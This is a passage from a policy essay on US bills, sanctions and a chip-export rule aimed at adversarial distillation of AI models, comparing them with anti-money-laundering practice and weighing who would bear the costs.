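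The bills differ most in their penalties. Under the House bill, a committee would vote on whether to add attackers and resellers identified after an initial assessment to the Entity List, and the president could freeze assets. The Senate bill would require both penalties and also apply them to those named in the initial assessment, unless the president certified that a waiver was in the national interest. The sponsors' press release, Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), says the Senate bill would "authorize" these penalties, which understates what the text requires.

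Compulsory penalties are hard to justify when officials can infer a person's purpose from traffic patterns. If officials identified the German researcher as an attacker, the researcher would face the same penalties as Alibaba unless the president intervened. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports legislation but recommends changing the House bill so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

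Neither bill protects people who build on a student model in good faith. They wouldn't count as attackers, but they could lose a supplier. If the Treasury froze Moonshot's assets, Cursor could no longer pay Moonshot or negotiate a licence with it. It is less clear whether Cursor could keep using Kimi weights it had already downloaded, because American sanctions law exempts some "informational materials".

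### What the government has done so far

The administration has threatened more than it has done. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an interagency panel approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government still hadn't listed any Chinese developer of open models over distillation.

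Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese model developers on 21 July, five days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). A day later, Johnson reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build K3. The Treasury does not appear to have sanctioned Moonshot since.

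The November rule on rented chips may do more damage to Moonshot than the accusation has. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The government can enforce the rule without proving distillation, because the rule depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

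That makes the rule easier to apply but less precise, and it doesn't target relays or data sellers. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption, but a Brazilian start-up with no link to China may have to wait for a licence.

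### China and America's allies

China's embassy in Washington has denied the accusations. TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* quotes its response that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". The quoted response doesn't address any particular account or dataset. The Chinese government could investigate the relays more easily than anyone abroad, since many already break its registration rules, but an investigation might produce evidence against its leading AI companies.

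TechRadar also describes a State Department cable asking American diplomats worldwide to raise distillation with their host governments. There is little public sign that those governments have joined in. Agencies from a dozen other countries co-signed a 2025 American advisory on Chinese hacking of telecommunications networks, but only American agencies issued the advisory on distillation. Both bills would require a diplomatic strategy for getting allies to help.

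The EU has focused on transparency, with rules on marking AI-generated content and summarising training data. These rules could produce useful evidence about distillation, but they don't make it an offence. European trade secret law also generally allows people to study a product they obtained lawfully, unless a valid legal duty forbids it. A European court would therefore face much the same argument about terms that ban distillation as an American one.

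### How well anti-money-laundering rules work

Anti-money-laundering rules intercept very little criminal money. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 percent of the money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 percent. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that between 2010 and 2014 European authorities froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1 percent. Ronald Pol, a researcher who studies these rules, calculated in 2020 that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

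Few suspicious activity reports lead to a prompt follow-up. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about their anti-money-laundering work in 2017. They had spent $2.4 billion, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the typical bank, police or prosecutors followed up on about 4 percent of the reports. If that share held across all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. Europol found that about 10 percent of reports in the EU led to further investigation.

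Banks also drop lawful customers because checking them costs more than they bring in, a practice called de-risking. In 2013, Barclays decided to close the accounts of many companies that migrants used to send money home, including Dahabshiil, the largest such company serving Somalia. Between 2011 and 2018, the number of active correspondent banking relationships worldwide fell by about a fifth, partly for this reason. A 2017 survey found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banking. Some of these customers turn to cash, which is harder for investigators to trace.

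Defenders of the rules reply that seizures are a poor measure of success. If a trafficker gives up on a bank because it asks questions, nobody seizes any money, but the trafficker has to use a slower or more expensive method. Estimates of total criminal income are also very rough. Investigators may search reports years later, without telling the bank that filed them. Criminal investigators at the US tax authority say that in more than four-fifths of the cases they recommend for prosecution, banks or other businesses had already filed a report on the main suspect.

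This is a fair defence of keeping the reports, though it doesn't show that they were necessary in those cases or that they justify their cost. The defence also depends on police being able to use the reports to arrest people and seize money. A report about a relay in Beijing would go to investigators who can do neither, and even a successful case wouldn't remove a capability from S1.

### Who would bear the costs in AI

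De-risking happens largely because regulators fine banks for missing launderers, while banks earn little from small customers. Neither bill in Congress would penalise a model provider that missed a distiller, and both would make its cooperation voluntary. The chip rule is closer to banking law, because it requires data centres to investigate their customers. A data centre might turn away even a lawful small laboratory if it had several Chinese investors, because identifying its ultimate parent would cost more than the contract was worth.

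Providers also have commercial reasons to be too strict, since a rival trained on their models' answers could cost them far more than a lost subscriber. A graduate student who tests models is easy to mistake for a distiller and brings in little money. A student banned by mistake can switch to another provider, but if providers share lists of suspects without sharing corrections, one mistake could lock the student out of every leading model.

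False accusations would also be hard on developers of open models. Upstage could show its training logs, but a volunteer who combined several datasets from Hugging Face may have no record of who wrote each answer. Comparing weights wouldn't help either if the accusation was about training on another model's outputs.

Small resellers would have to check their customers and keep records for each one. Amazon or Microsoft could spread that cost over very many customers, but a company that resells several models to businesses in one country could not. Providers might then stop dealing with small resellers. Some of the resellers' customers would probably turn to relays, just as some people who lose their bank accounts turn to cash.

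A provider could avoid some of these harms by slowing a suspicious account while it investigates, giving the customer a reason and a quick appeal, and telling other providers when it reverses a decision. Banks can't be this open about their suspicious activity reports. Giving reasons would help some distillers adapt, but the provider could name the rule it believes the customer broke without revealing how it detected the violation.

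### Existing powers or new restrictions

Ibrahim Dagher, Kevin Xiao and Tal Feldman argued in November 2026 in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that resellers are selling access illegally and that the US government already has the tools to pursue them. They note that resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. A case against a relay is therefore much easier to prove than one against a model developer. An investigator could buy access, send a distinctive prompt and ask the provider which account forwarded it. This would link the seller to the account without any statistical evidence about models.

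Just Security also favours using established legal powers, in stages of increasing severity. The Center for Data Innovation, however, thinks existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably not enough against coordinated, state-affiliated campaigns.

The main obstacle is that an operator in Beijing may own nothing in the United States, and China is very unlikely to hand anyone over for trial. Sanctions could still make American companies, including Microsoft-owned GitHub, stop serving the operator. But relays are easy to replace, so action against the businesses that supply many relays with accounts and internet connections would probably have a longer-lasting effect.

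Sokhansanj, writing in Lawfare in July, doubts that distillation justifies new restrictions and argues that the idea of theft has no limit if every breach of a provider's terms counts as theft. Elon Musk testified in court that AI companies generally distil one another's models, and that his own company, xAI, had done so to some extent with OpenAI's. The leading developers also trained their models on other people's writing and software. Giving them broad new rights over what others learn from those models would concentrate power in a few companies.

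Later events have weakened one part of this argument. Sokhansanj accepted that a trade secret claim would look different if distillers could get a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July saw no evidence that they could. In September, OpenAI described a campaign to extract that reasoning. This helps OpenAI's case against whoever ran the campaign, but it doesn't answer Sokhansanj's larger objection that nobody has shown how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities.

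Sokhansanj also wants the government to pursue false accounts and proxy networks, and accepts that sanctions may have a place, although they may work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation. To penalise a relay, the government has to prove how somebody got access, which account records and test purchases can show, while penalising S1's developer requires proof of what the model learned from and what the developer knew. The relays are therefore the better place to start, and the government can pursue them without first settling whether distillation is theft.
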